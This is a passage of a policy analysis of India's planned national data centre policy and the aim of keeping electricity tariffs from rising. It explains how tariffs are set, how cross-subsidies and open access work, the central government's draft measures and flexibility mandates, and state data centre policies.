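# India's planned national data centre policy and the aim of avoiding higher electricity tariffs

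## The October 2026 announcement and how electricity is priced in India

India is preparing a national policy for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence. The national government, known in India as the Centre, wants many more of them but says it does not want them to raise electricity prices for everyone else. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), announced the policy in New Delhi on 14 October 2026. According to Business Standard's *Govt to roll out data centre policy as concerns grow* (2026), India had no dedicated policy for the sector at that point; developers obtained approvals under general environmental and building rules, and some states offered their own incentives.

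Data centres still use only about 0.5% of India's electricity. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the central government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, said on the day of the announcement that the share could reach 2% over the next decade, according to webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026). But large projects are likely to be concentrated in six states, according to Mint's *India's data centre electricity demand makes planners go back to drawing board*: Andhra Pradesh, Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra, Telangana, Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. Electricity prices also differ from state to state, so the 2% national figure is a poor guide to a household's bill in Mumbai or Visakhapatnam.

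### What the minister said

Prasada was speaking at a conclave on bringing AI into the power sector, which the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the central government's planning body for electricity, hosted. The fullest record of his words is a report by the news agency ANI, published in The Tribune as *Green power generation struggling to keep pace with AI growth*. He said India was "rolling out a policy for data centers" because it is "a very fertile ground" for hyperscale data centres, the very large kind that companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft build.

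"In some countries, the data centers are taking away the power used by consumers," he then said, without naming any. As a result, he said, "the consumers have to pay more for the power", and "we don't want to get into that".

The rest of the speech was mostly about supply. He said that technology was moving faster than power generation, especially green power, and that whichever country had green power would have the edge in AI. India would "ramp up production", he said, which was the closest he came to proposing a remedy. That would address scarcity, but it leaves open who pays for the extra power stations and lines.

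He did not say what the policy would contain, when it would appear or what legal form it would take. A "policy" in India can be anything from a statement of intent to a document that ministries then turn into binding rules.

News outlets filled some of the gap with their own wording. The phrase "without a hike in electricity tariffs", which accompanied the story, came from an outlet and appears in none of his reported remarks. Mint wrote that the government wanted to ensure that rising demand "does not increase power costs for consumers". ANI narrowed this to "ordinary consumers", and Business Today's *India's data centre policy* said India wanted to avoid a "growing electricity bill situation". These paraphrases are fair, but each is firmer than his loose remark, and the one about tariffs turns a worry about other countries' experience into something close to a guarantee.

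By early December 2026 the press had reported no draft, no consultation and no further ministerial statement on the policy. On the day of Prasada's speech, NITI Aayog launched a separate evaluation framework to help states plan for data centres. Its recommendations include a single digital window for approvals, according to Hindustan Times' *NITI Aayog launches data centre framework, asks states to ensure sustainability* (2026). In early December, Business Standard's *AI, data centre load to figure in power ministry's revised demand outlook* reported that the power ministry planned to count data centres in its next demand forecasts. MeitY had already called in industry in August 2025 to discuss a "National Data Centre Policy 2025", as Digital India's *Industry Consultation Meeting of National Data Centre Policy 2025* (2025) records. In September 2026 the country's top power official said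 that a new National Electricity Policy would probably set terms for large consumers such as data centres, according to Financial Express' *Customised power policy likely for data centres, green hydrogen units*. It is not known whether Prasada had either of these policies in mind.

### Three ways to read the aim

A tariff is the regulated price that a class of consumers pays for electricity. Prasada's aim could mean that tariffs will not rise at all while the data centre industry grows, or only that data centres will not cause a rise, even if other factors do. It could also concern supply, meaning that homes and firms already on the grid will not lose power to data centres.

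At least two states had already raised tariffs before the announcement, so a promise of no rises at all could not have been kept. Madhya Pradesh's regulator had allowed an increase of 4.80% for the financial year 2026-27, after a request for 10.19%, according to MPERC's *Highlights of Retail Supply Tariff Order for FY 2026-27* (2026). Jharkhand had raised tariffs for every class of consumer, according to CSIS's *Jharkhand increases retail electricity tariffs for all categories* (2026). Neither state is on Mint's list of likely data centre hubs. Tariffs rise for many reasons, including fuel costs, wages and old debts, and a policy for a single industry could not prevent all of these increases.

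"No rise caused by data centres" is a more modest aim but harder to check, because it requires comparing people's actual bills with what they would have paid without data centres. In Maharashtra, the regulator has planned falling prices, with a 26% cut over five years for homes that use up to 100 units (kilowatt-hours) a month, according to Lokmat Times. If data centres slowed that fall, those households would pay more than they otherwise would have, even though their tariff fell every year. Tariffs could also rise in a state where new data centres had kept them from rising further.

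Pankaj Agarwal, the power secretary, said in November 2026 that power had been in surplus during the sunny hours of October, yet on some days "we could barely meet the demand during the evening peak" (Keshari 2026, *Power sector needs ₹200 trillion investment by 2047*). He attributed the strain to a weak monsoon, heat and irrigation, and did not blame data centres. His remark still supports the reading about supply, because it shows how little spare power there is after sunset for a large new consumer that runs around the clock.

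Of the three, Prasada's words best support the aim of no rise in tariffs caused by data centres. He says India should avoid a situation in which data centres take power and consumers pay more as a result. Lost supply is the mechanism, and the harm he names is the higher price.

Scarcity is only one way data centres could raise tariffs. Bills could still rise in a state with ample power if its electricity company built lines and substations for a data centre and spread the cost over all its customers. An aim that covered only scarcity would protect consumers from half the problem at best. Prasada also did not say how the aim would be measured, or whether "consumers" means only households or includes the factories and shops that also buy from the grid. In India, those groups pay very different prices.

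### What a data centre draws from the grid

The servers in a data centre store and process data, and they turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The cooling equipment that removes this heat also needs power. The servers handle requests at all hours, and an owner of expensive chips has little reason to leave them idle. The site's load, meaning the power it draws at any moment, is therefore far steadier than that of a home or an office, which varies with the weather and the working day.

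Debasish Mishra of the consultancy Deloitte told Mint that the coming data centres or clusters would probably each draw about 2 gigawatts (GW) around the clock. At that rate, each would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours, or 17.5 billion units, a year. That is more than all of India's data centres together used in 2024, which was 10 to 15 terawatt-hours by the estimate Mint gives.

Mint reported that India's total data centre capacity is expected to grow from about 1.2 GW in 2025 to 10 GW by the end of the decade, with yearly consumption of 40 to 45 terawatt-hours. Running at full capacity all year, 10 GW would use nearly 88 terawatt-hours. Either the forecasters expect data centres to run at about half their rated capacity, or they expect much of the capacity to arrive late and fill up slowly. The gap between capacity and use matters for prices because engineers have to size a substation for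 the most a customer may draw, while much of the money to pay for it comes from charges on the electricity the customer actually uses.

### From the power station to the bill

Most Indian consumers buy their electricity from a distribution company, or discom, which supplies the homes, farms and firms in its area. The discom buys power from generators, largely under long contracts. These typically include a fixed charge for having the plant available and a variable charge for the fuel used to generate each unit. The discom also pays to use the high-voltage transmission network and has to cover the costs of its own local wires, staff, loans and losses.

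A discom cannot choose the price at which it passes this on, because every state has an electricity regulatory commission (the state commission, from here on) that sets retail tariffs. The discom files an estimate of its costs for the coming year or years, which regulators call the aggregate revenue requirement. Consumers may object. The commission then decides how much of the claim to allow and issues a tariff order that divides the allowed amount among classes of consumer.

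Figures for Tata Power's distribution business in Mumbai show the step in the middle. For 2026-27 the company estimated that it needed Rs 5,004 crore (a crore is ten million), and the state commission allowed Rs 4,591 crore, about 8% less, according to MERC (2025), the Maharashtra commission. Dividing the allowed cost by the units sold gives what regulators call the average cost of supply:

average cost of supply = allowed yearly cost ÷ units sold

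For Tata Power in 2026-27 it is Rs 6.98 a unit. A new data centre changes both parts of the fraction, adding the discom's cost of serving it to the numerator and the units it uses to the denominator.

The estimate is never exactly right, so commissions correct for the error later in a step called the true-up. They compare what a discom spent with what they had allowed, and carry the difference into a later order. Andhra Pradesh's order for 2026-27, for example, includes corrections for 2024-25, according to APERC's *Tariff for Retail Sale of Electricity during FY 2026-27*. A cost that a data centre causes in one year can therefore appear among many others in other people's bills two years later.

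Tariff orders can also be challenged, as happened in Maharashtra. The state's electricity commission issued an order in March 2025. The state-owned discom, MSEDCL, requested a review, citing errors, and the commission partly granted the request in June. Consumers then argued in the Bombay High Court that the commission had breached natural justice. In November the court set aside the June order and required a fresh decision after public consultation. MSEDCL appealed to the Supreme Court, which also sent the matter back for a public hearing. The commission issued its new order on 25 March 2026. The Deccan Chamber of Commerce Industries & Agriculture's *MERC Order dated 25th March 2026* (2026) sets out this sequence. The Hitavada's *MERC's final review order gives relief to household consumers, farmers* reported that the commission had held hearings in six places and considered nearly 2,000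 objections before issuing the new order. A central government minister who wants to keep tariffs from changing has to contend with this process, whatever powers the Centre turns out to have over it.

A discom's bill has two main parts. The fixed charge (for large consumers, the demand charge) depends on the size of the connection or the highest load, and the customer pays it each month regardless of use. The energy charge depends on the units used. Much of a discom's own cost is fixed, and if it recovers that cost mostly through energy charges, a customer who reserves a large connection but uses little electricity leaves other customers to cover the shortfall. The Maharashtra commission has been gradually raising fixed and demand charges and lowering energy charges to offset the increases, according to MERC (2022).

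Commissions also have to decide how much of the fixed cost each class of consumer should bear. APTEL (2025), the tribunal that hears appeals against their orders, sets out a method from Andhra Pradesh, which assumes that the fixed cost of buying power depends mainly on the system's peak demand. The analyst finds the busiest hour of the morning and the busiest hour of the evening, then divides the cost in proportion to how much power each class was drawing at those times. The method treats farms differently because discoms restrict their supply to hours when power stations would otherwise stand idle. A data centre that runs day and night is on the grid at both peaks, so it would bear a full share of the cost, while a factory that closed at five would not bear the evening part.

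### Who pays more than cost, and who pays less

Indian commissions deliberately charge some consumers, mostly firms, more than it costs to supply them so that others can pay less. This cross-subsidy is the main reason a price averaged over all consumers hides so much about what each class pays.

MSEDCL's average cost of supply in Maharashtra in 2025-26 works out at about Rs 9.25 a unit, based on The Hitavada's *Power tariff set to rise by 5 per cent*. That figure comes from the June 2025 order that the court later struck down, so it is only a rough benchmark for the rates that took effect in April 2026. The Maharashtra rates below come from Lokmat Times. The clearest examples of farm rates are from other states. APERC lists free power for farmers in Andhra Pradesh, and CSIS's *Haryana publishes its tariff order for 2026-27* (2026) gives a rate of 10 paise (Rs 0.10) for tubewells.

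| Consumer, 2026-27 | State | Rupees per unit | Against Rs 9.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, up to 100 units a month | Maharashtra | 7.10 | 23% below |
| Home, 100 to 300 units | Maharashtra | 12.94 | 40% above |
| Large industry | Maharashtra | 10.71 | 16% above |
| Commercial premises | Andhra Pradesh | 9.95 | different cost base |
| Farm | Andhra Pradesh | free | different cost base |
| Farm tubewell | Haryana | 0.10 | different cost base |

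These figures only partly support the usual claim that firms subsidise households. A household in Maharashtra that uses little electricity pays well under the average cost, but one with moderate use pays more for its extra units than a large factory pays per unit. If the higher rate applies only to units above the first 100, as is common in India, a home using 200 units a month pays about Rs 10 a unit on average, which is still above cost. It therefore matters which households officials mean when they speak of protecting "consumers".

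The comparison with average cost also understates large industry's contribution. A big user takes its supply at high voltage and makes little use of local wires, so it costs less than average to supply and contributes more than 16%. This makes such customers valuable to a discom. MSEDCL complained that large consumers were installing so many of their own solar panels that its sales to them would fall, along with its average revenue per unit. MSEDCL (2025) warned that the trend would disrupt the cross-subsidy built into its tariffs.

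The class a commission puts data centres in therefore has a large effect on what they pay for electricity. A state that wants to attract them might ask for a cheaper class. The Maharashtra commission refused a similar request from hotels in its March 2026 order. It kept hotels in the commercial class and said that if the government wants to encourage tourism, it should pay subsidies or refunds so that other consumers don't bear the cost. The same reasoning would apply to data centres.

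In Andhra Pradesh, where Google plans a $15 billion data centre at Visakhapatnam, the state government covers part of the cost of electricity. For 2026-27, the state's electricity commission approved costs of Rs 59,158 crore for its three discoms. Tariffs will bring in Rs 41,510 crore, about 70%, and other income will cover a little more. The state government has agreed to pay the remaining Rs 14,256 crore, plus some adjustments that bring its total to Rs 15,791 crore. Free power for farms accounts for three-quarters of the Rs 14,256 crore gap, or around Rs 49,000 a year for each of the nearly 22 lakh (2.2 million) farm consumers.

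Because the state pays, APERC could announce that no class of consumer would face a higher tariff. This benefits households, but it also shows that a state like this could meet Prasada's headline aim of avoiding higher tariffs even if data centres raised the discoms' costs. The government could cover the increase with taxpayers' money.

Costs that tariffs don't cover can also end up as debt. A discom that is not allowed to raise its prices and gets no subsidy has to borrow, and its customers or its state government will pay the interest later. Keshari put the discoms' outstanding borrowings at Rs 7.26 lakh crore (Rs 7.26 trillion) in March 2025, in a year when their combined profit was a little over Rs 2,600 crore.

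### Buying around the discom

Indian law allows a large consumer to buy power from a generator or trader of its choice instead of its discom, and to have it delivered over the public grid for a charge, an arrangement called open access. For a data centre, this may mean cheaper power or a direct contract with a solar or wind farm.

The discom then loses the sale and the customer's subsidy of other customers' tariffs. A cross-subsidy surcharge on open access buyers is meant to make up for this. MERC (2023) capped the surcharge at 20% of the average cost of supply, in line with rules the Centre issued in December 2022. At a cost of Rs 9.25 a unit, the cap would be Rs 1.85. States adjust the charge within their limits, and Jharkhand raised both the surcharge and the fee for using local wires in the same order that raised its retail tariffs. The sums can be modest. In Andhra Pradesh, the surcharge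 and a related grid charge will together bring in Rs 373 crore in 2026-27, against the gap of more than Rs 14,000 crore.

In a captive power arrangement, the consumers partly own the plant and use most of its output. The plant may stand next to the data centre or supply it over the grid from hundreds of kilometres away. The Electricity Act of 2003 exempts captive users from the cross-subsidy surcharge, which gives a company with large and steady demand a good reason to take a stake in a power station.

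Whether this hurts other consumers depends on whether the customer used to buy from the discom. When an existing factory moves to captive power, the remaining customers have to pay for contracts and wires that the discom bought partly for that factory. A data centre that relies on captive power from its first day takes no revenue away from the discom, but it also does not help hold down household tariffs, as it would if it bought from the discom at an industrial rate. It may still need the public grid to deliver power from a distant plant and to provide backup when the plant stops.

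## The government's case and the measures in its drafts

The Centre's ministers and officials have argued at conferences and in Parliament, rather than in any single document, that data centres need not raise other people's bills. Taken together, their statements make the case that the industry brings in money, uses little of the country's power and can afford to pay for the new supply it needs.

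### Growth without a burden on others

The government sees data centres as a $200 billion opportunity, Mint reported in October 2026, though press reports do not explain whether the figure means investment or revenue, or over how many years. Prime Minister Narendra Modi has invited "the whole world's data to reside in India". S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, made a more cautious case in April 2025. He acknowledged that data centres face resistance because they use a lot of power and create few jobs, but argued that India had to build them now to take advantage of the technology, according to LatestLY's *IT Ministry in Talks with Power Min to Address Datacentre Energy Requirement*.

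The government's case on electricity starts with how little the industry uses. Prasada told the upper house of Parliament in August 2026 that data centre capacity had quadrupled since 2020, to about 1,575 MW, but was still less than 1% of India's installed power capacity, according to ETV Bharat's *India Pushes For Greener Data Centres As Capacity Nearly Quadruples* (2026).

Data centres would also make up a small share of the growth in demand. In its *Draft National Electricity Policy, 2026* (2026), the power ministry aims to raise average consumption to 2,000 units a person by 2030, from 1,488 in 2025-26. For nearly 1.5 billion people, that is over 700 terawatt-hours more a year. Under the forecast that Mint reported, data centres would account for about 30 of those terawatt-hours, or 4%, and homes, farms, factories and vehicles for the rest.

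India is also adding supply quickly. Agarwal, the power secretary, counted around 60 GW of new generating capacity in the year to November 2026, 87% of it from non-fossil sources, according to Keshari. According to webindia123's *India's growing clean energy capacity can support data centre expansion* (2026), Mayank Tewari of the renewable energy ministry considers the country well equipped to meet data centres' future needs. Batteries can store solar power for the evening, and Agarwal puts their cost at about Rs 4 a unit, down from Rs 10 in 2023, Financial Express reported. For the longer term, the central government is counting on nuclear plants, which run day and night. It wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047, and the SHANTI Act of December 2025 is meant to bring in private companies.

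Krishnan said data centres can "afford to pay premium rates", so they could turn to somewhat more expensive sources, such as gas, when green power runs short. If they paid the whole cost of that supply, none of it would reach household bills, but no measure in the central government's drafts would require them to do so.

The government's case is weakest at night, when solar panels produce nothing. Only about 8 GW of the year's 60 GW of new capacity runs on fossil fuel. The power ministry's draft policy still gives coal a critical role in meeting round-the-clock demand. In November 2026 the power minister, Manohar Lal, said that eight sites for nuclear plants were ready for inspection and that states had offered 25 to 30 for development, so new plants there are unlikely to serve data centres this decade. Krishnan conceded that green power is not always available when a customer needs it. He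 called the substations that connect data centres to the grid an even bigger issue.

### The IT ministry's drafts and the tax holiday

Prasada announced the policy without saying what it would contain, but the Centre has set out related measures elsewhere. By early December 2026, three of these measures were past the drafting stage.

| Measure | Responsible body | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
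| Data centre policy, November 2020 | MeitY | Draft, never in force |
| Data centre policy, September 2025 | MeitY | Draft, not adopted |
| Tax holiday to 2047 for foreign cloud providers | Central government | Granted |
| Grid connection standards, July 2026 | Central Electricity Authority | Draft, comments closed 2 September |
| National Electricity Policy, January 2026 | Power ministry | Revised draft, with other ministries |
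| Transmission lines and batteries for renewable power | Cabinet | Approved 30 September 2026 |
| Grants for energy storage | Cabinet | Approved 4 November 2026 |

In the 2020 draft, MeitY proposed quicker approvals and "infrastructure status", which makes long-term loans easier to get. The Centre granted that status separately in 2022 but had not implemented the policy by December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Data centre certification framework to be tweaked for AI readiness* (2025). Cheaper loans and faster permits would lower the cost of building a data centre, but neither measure addresses what other customers pay for electricity. They would also bring the data centre's load onto the grid sooner, giving the discom less time to arrange power.

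The second draft is more generous. Aryan reported in *Govt proposes tax exemption of up to 20 years* that developers would qualify for the exemption by meeting targets on capacity, jobs and power usage effectiveness. Power usage effectiveness is the total electricity a site uses divided by the part that reaches its computers. A site with 100 MW of computers draws 160 MW if the ratio is 1.6 and 130 MW if it is 1.3. The 30 MW reduction comes from cooling and other overheads, and it lowers demand on the grid in the evening as well as at noon.

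An efficiency target could reduce the strain from each data centre. The capacity target works against this, because developers earn the tax break partly by building more. Operators can also use the power they save on cooling to run more servers.

MeitY also planned to ask the finance ministry for an input tax credit, which would let data centre companies subtract the goods and services tax they pay on construction, cooling and electrical equipment from the tax they owe on their sales. Like the 20-year exemption, it would cost the treasury money without adding to a discom's expenses. Tax breaks affect tariffs only indirectly, by attracting more data centres. They also leave operators with more money to spend on electricity, which ought to make Krishnan's premium rates easier to charge. MeitY could have made the exemption depend on paying for substations or drawing less power in the evening,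 but Aryan reports no such condition.

The draft's electricity provisions mostly cover how data centres would get power. MeitY would coordinate with the power ministry, the Central Electricity Authority and the Central Transmission Utility, which plans the interstate grid, to secure the data centres' supply. This could prevent delays and help engineers put lines in the right places, but it would not determine who would pay for the lines.

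An official told Aryan that MeitY had also proposed uniform guidelines for using and storing renewable energy. Rules that differ from state to state make it harder for a company to plan a solar plant and battery in one state for a data centre in another. Common rules might make this easier, and the stored power could reduce what the data centre takes from the grid after dark. The benefit to other customers depends on when the battery discharges, because using it at three in the morning to meet a renewable energy target does not reduce demand during the evening peak.

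The same official spoke of encouraging small modular reactors, nuclear units small enough for a factory to build in sections, near data centre parks. A reactor beside a data centre would need fewer long-distance lines, and its steady output would suit the load. When the reactor stopped for refuelling or repairs, the data centre would need the grid to supply its full demand, possibly for weeks, so someone would have to keep that spare capacity ready and pay for it all year.

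Aryan's account of the 2025 draft mentions no measure that would protect other consumers from higher tariffs. That draft was MeitY's latest known attempt at a data centre policy before Prasada's speech. Either the ministry has since addressed tariffs, or Prasada described an aim for which it had not yet drafted any measures.

The Centre has already granted eligible foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they use data centres in India, according to a NITI Aayog statement in EdexLive's *NITI Aayog framework demands domestic R&D and varsity tie-ups*. The holiday lasts about two decades, roughly as long as the exemption in MeitY's draft, but it benefits the companies that run cloud services and not necessarily those that own the data centres. It fits Modi's invitation to bring the world's data to India. It also means Indian power stations will serve computing for customers abroad,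 so electricity demand could grow much faster than India's own use of AI and cloud services.

### Public money for storage and transmission

In autumn 2026 the Cabinet approved two schemes that are not specifically for data centres but could help more with the evening electricity peak than anything in MeitY's drafts.

The storage scheme, which the Cabinet cleared on 4 November, offers Rs 14,500 crore in viability gap funding, a grant towards the cost of projects that would otherwise have to charge too much to find buyers. Keshari reported in *Cabinet clears ₹14,500 crore VGF scheme for 92 GWh energy storage capacity* that the money will support 92 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage by the financial year 2030-31. Batteries will supply 30 GWh and pumped storage 60 GWh. Pumped storage uses surplus power to move water uphill, then generates electricity when the water runs back down through turbines.

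Discoms can receive support for both kinds, and competitive bidding will decide who builds them and at what price. A discom with stored solar power can buy less of the expensive evening electricity, so the saving can reach all its customers. But the grants cover only 15% of the estimated Rs 97,600 crore investment. Most of the rest will have to come from the price of the stored electricity, and ultimately from bills. The requirement that battery projects have at least 40% Indian content could also raise their cost if imported parts are cheaper.

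The scheme would add 170% of India's existing grid storage, which implies that the country has about 54 GWh now and would have around 146 GWh afterwards. That is well short of the 411 GWh the Cabinet estimates India will need in 2031-32. Data centres could take up much of the addition. ETV Bharat reports a Central Electricity Authority estimate that they may demand up to 17 GW by that year. Supplying 17 GW from storage for four evening hours would take 68 GWh, nearly three-quarters of what the scheme will build.

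Storage can also save money on transmission lines. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who announced the decision, pointed out that these lines are often underused at night, when there is no solar power to carry. Batteries and pumped storage can send power along them then, which reduces the need for new lines, according to IBC World News' *Cabinet clears energy, minerals and statistics reforms*.

The Cabinet had approved the other scheme, the third phase of the Green Energy Corridor, on 30 September. By 2032-33, it will build lines within states to carry up to 135 GW of renewable power and add 50 GWh of batteries. The Centre will pay Rs 54,082 crore, or 29%, of the total cost of about Rs 1.86 lakh crore (Rs 1.86 trillion), according to IANS's *Cabinet clears Rs 1.86 lakh crore green energy scheme* (2026). The central money is meant to offset the charges for using the new lines and so keep down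 the price of power.

That still leaves about Rs 1.32 lakh crore, much of which the companies that build and own the lines will need to recover from their users. Whether bills rise or fall depends on how much cheaper the new solar and wind power is than the power it replaces, and on whether it is available when needed. Data centres would also benefit from these lines. If they use a large share of the new power, the way states divide the charges will decide whether they also pay a large share of the cost.

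### Making large consumers bend

Storage shifts supply into the evening. The power ministry also wants large consumers to shift some of their demand out of it.

The ministry's January draft of the electricity policy does not mention data centres, but it includes demand response, in which customers cut or move their consumption when the grid is short of power. Agarwal said in September that the ministry had since added "flexibility mandates" because new data centres and green hydrogen plants are so large that they can cause fluctuations on the grid. Keshari explains in *Draft National Electricity Policy sent to Cabinet for consultations* that such a mandate requires large consumers to adjust, shift or reduce their use when the local grid is under stress. In the published accounts of his remarks, Agarwal does not say how much these consumers would have to cut, for how long or at what notice.

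A data centre could comply by delaying some of its computing or by running its servers on batteries. It could pause the training of an AI model for an hour, but not a bank payment. To draw nothing from the grid for four hours every evening, a 100 MW site would need 400,000 units of stored power. At Agarwal's figure of Rs 4 a unit, storage would cost Rs 16 lakh (Rs 1.6 million) a day. Averaged over the 2.4 million units the site uses daily, that is 67 paise a unit, about 6% of the Rs 10.71 a unit that a large factory pays in Maharashtra. At the 2023 price of storage, it would have been Rs 1.67 a unit.

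Under this arrangement, the data centre would pay and everyone on the grid would benefit at peak demand. A flexibility mandate is therefore the closest thing in the Centre's drafts to a remedy for the harm Prasada described. However, the batteries have to recharge, and if they did so over eight sunny hours, the site would draw 150 MW at midday instead of 100 MW. It would then need a bigger connection unless it had its own solar panels.

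Analysts cited in Financial Express' report on the mandates support them but expect them to be expensive at first. Alekhya Datta of the energy institute TERI warned that making storage or flexible demand compulsory would raise upfront costs and complicate operations. Vibhuti Garg of IEEFA, an energy finance institute, expected less stress at peak hours and less wasted solar and wind power, but said large consumers would need to spend significantly on batteries and control systems.

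#### Prices by the hour

Time-of-day tariffs use prices to encourage the same shift. In the January draft, the ministry tells state commissions to set different rates for peak hours, especially when there is no solar power, and to begin time-of-use tariffs with industrial and commercial customers. A data centre with batteries could then save money by buying power at midday and using it in the evening.

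A data centre without batteries can pay less under a time-of-day tariff than under a flat one. Suppose it pays Rs 10 a unit at ordinary times, Rs 12 during four evening hours and Rs 8 during eight sunny hours. If it draws the same power all day, it pays Rs 9.67 a unit on average, less than a flat Rs 10. The evening rate would have to reach Rs 14 to cancel out the midday discount. The lower average may be fair if midday power is that cheap to supply. But commissions can't assume that a time-of-day tariff will raise the bill for a steady load or persuade its owner to change anything.

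#### Signals from the control room

The third approach is technical. On 31 July 2026, the Central Electricity Authority published draft standards for connecting to the grid, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Consumers with 50 MW or more at their connection point would need equipment to receive signals from the load despatch centre, the control room that balances a region's supply and demand. The centre could use these signals to request a change in active power, which runs equipment, or reactive power, which helps keep the voltage steady. NITI Aayog's framework would have states require automated demand response from data centres above 20 MW, according to The Indian Express' *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres*.

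The draft standards would also require anyone who connects at 33 kilovolts or above to take part in load shedding, the deliberate cutting of supply to prevent a wider failure. If a user broke the rules, the Authority could have it disconnected until it complied. Users would be responsible for designing and building their own equipment, so data centres would pay that part of the cost.

These rules would help to maintain supply to other customers in an emergency. Their effect on demand on ordinary evenings is less certain. Equipment that can receive a signal makes flexible demand possible, but somebody still has to decide when to send the signal, how far a data centre must respond and whether to pay it for responding. If a data centre responds only a few times a year, the discom will still have to contract for nearly all of the centre's evening power.

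### Tariffs that could rise regardless

The electricity policy is the most important of the unfinished measures because it covers how commissions set everyone's tariffs. The power ministry issued the draft on 20 January 2026 to replace a policy from 2005. On 24 September Agarwal announced that it had gone to other ministries for comment before a Cabinet decision. Business Standard's *Draft National Electricity Policy 2026 sent to Cabinet* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that the process "shouldn't be taking very long", while Keshari quotes him as saying the same day that it would "take some time". By early December no outlet had reported that the Cabinet had approved the policy.

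Several of its clauses would change what a data centre contributes to the system. One would let commissions release discoms from their duty to supply consumers who can buy their own power and have a contracted load of 1 MW or more. The ministry argues that discoms now sign contracts to supply these customers and are left with the fixed costs when the customers buy elsewhere. Without the duty, a discom would not have to commit to power stations for a data centre that might never open, but it might also lose a customer that would have paid more than the cost of supply.

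A surcharge could make up for some of that loss, but the ministry wants to reduce surcharges. It would exempt factories and railways altogether and wants to promote open access to renewable power free of surcharges. A data centre that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876 million units a year. At Maharashtra's maximum surcharge of about Rs 1.85 a unit, it would pay about Rs 162 crore a year towards other customers' tariffs. If it bought solar and wind power under a full exemption, it would pay none of this. As with captive power, household tariffs would not have to rise as a result, but the surcharge revenue could have helped lower them.

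Commissions would also move more of the fixed cost into demand charges, making it more expensive for a data centre to reserve a large connection and leave it half used. When fixed charges are higher for homes, households that use little electricity save less by limiting their use.

Under the grid clauses, transmission companies would build ahead of demand, without first getting the agreement of those who will benefit, and would provide substations with spare connection points in industrial and high-demand areas. Data centres could then connect quickly, but if they never came, the substations would still have to be paid for. The ministry also proposes measures against companies that hold grid connections without any commitment to buy or sell power, which should discourage the most speculative applications.

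Other clauses would put pressure on tariffs even if no more data centres opened. The ministry wants commissions to reduce cross-subsidies gradually and keep every tariff at or above half the average cost of supply, and it wants states to avoid free power. This would most obviously affect cheap or free farm power in states such as Haryana and Andhra Pradesh, although a state could still pay a subsidy in advance to cover the difference. The smallest household consumers in Maharashtra pay Rs 7.10 a unit, already well above half of the Rs 9.25 benchmark. They would still lose some support as cross-subsidies shrank, and closing the gap completely would add Rs 2.15 a unit. If factories also stopped contributing, more of the burden would fall on commercial customers, state budgets and households that use more power. A data centre on a commercial tariff would then be worth even more to its discom.

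#### Monthly changes

The ministry also proposes to add any increase in the cost of buying power to bills automatically each month. ANI's *Draft Power Policy* (2026) reports that the government told Parliament in August that this was only a proposal, not a nationwide system already in force.

In a tight month, a discom that sells one billion units might have to buy 50 million of them at Rs 10 each instead of the Rs 5 it had planned for. This would add Rs 25 crore to its costs, or 25 paise for every unit sold, and a home that uses 100 units would pay Rs 25 more. The increase would be the same whether the cause was a heatwave, a broken power station or a new data centre.

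Most state commissions already allow some automatic adjustment of this kind, within limits. In *Comments on MoP Draft National Electricity Policy, 2026*, Anoop Singh, who runs the Centre for Energy Regulation at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, asks for the policy to recognise those limits. He also suggests replacing "increases" in the text with "change", which would let customers benefit when costs fall, and asks commissions to analyse every year why tariffs rose. If these analyses separated out the cost of serving large new loads, the central government could use them to check whether Prasada's aim is being met.

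The ministry suggests stabilisation funds to soften the monthly changes. The government has not specified how large they would be or how much of an increase they would absorb, according to Outlook Money's *What the draft power policy could mean for your electricity bill*. Singh expects states with large unpaid costs from earlier years to use up any reasonable amount quickly, and he fears that the money would hide discoms' inefficiency.

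#### The index

The clause on late tariff orders fits least well with a promise of stable tariffs. Commissions would have to issue each tariff order before the financial year begins. If a commission issued none, tariffs would change automatically in line with an index. Down To Earth's *Centre proposes automatic tariff revisions to curb losses at state power firms* describes this as a safeguard against the losses that build up when regulators delay. The state commissions would have to devise the index, according to Mint's *Draft National Electricity Policy set for inter-ministerial consultation*.

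When a commission accepts a cost but leaves it out of the current tariff, the discom carries the cost forward as a "regulatory asset" to recover from customers later. Mint puts the backlog at around Rs 3 lakh crore, and the ministry has good reason to want commissions to stop adding to it.

Tariffs tied to an index would nevertheless change without anyone examining the discom's claims, at least until the commission reviewed them. Such scrutiny led Madhya Pradesh's commission to allow less than half of the increase requested for 2026-27. An index could fall, but one that followed wages, fuel or general prices would usually rise. A 5% rise would add Rs 35 a month to the bill of a home that used 100 units a month at Rs 7 each.

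Anyone checking whether Prasada's aim had been met would then have to separate the effect of data centres on tariffs from those of monthly adjustments, shrinking cross-subsidies and the recovery of old costs. If a commission missed its deadline, the index would apply even in a state with no data centres.

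## The case made by state governments and developers

State governments have been writing their own data centre policies while the Centre prepares a national one. Telangana published the first in 2016, according to The Indian Express' *What is in Gujarat's new data centre policy?* (2026), and Tamil Nadu, Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra and others followed. By early 2026, 15 states were using either a dedicated policy or a broader industrial or IT policy to attract data centres, Tripathi, Bagui and colleagues found in *Scaling India's Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026).

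### Why states compete

A developer can usually choose among several states, and state governments assume it will go where power is cheap and approvals are quick. A state that offers neither would lose jobs, taxes and suppliers to its neighbours. Electricity matters so much because it is the largest part of a data centre's running costs, as Anujesh Dwivedi of Deloitte points out in Financial Express' *Power, water perks redraw data-centre map as states chase AI boom*.

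State governments hope data centres will bring large investments. Gujarat, which launched its policy in July 2026, wants Rs 6 lakh crore (Rs 6 trillion) of investment and 7.5 GW of data centre capacity. It also argues that it has enough electricity for the data centres, with nearly 74 GW of installed power capacity, according to IANS (2026). The planned data centres would equal about a tenth of that, although installed capacity counts solar panels at their maximum output. Developers would get single-window approvals and looser building rules, and state law would treat their sites as an essential service.

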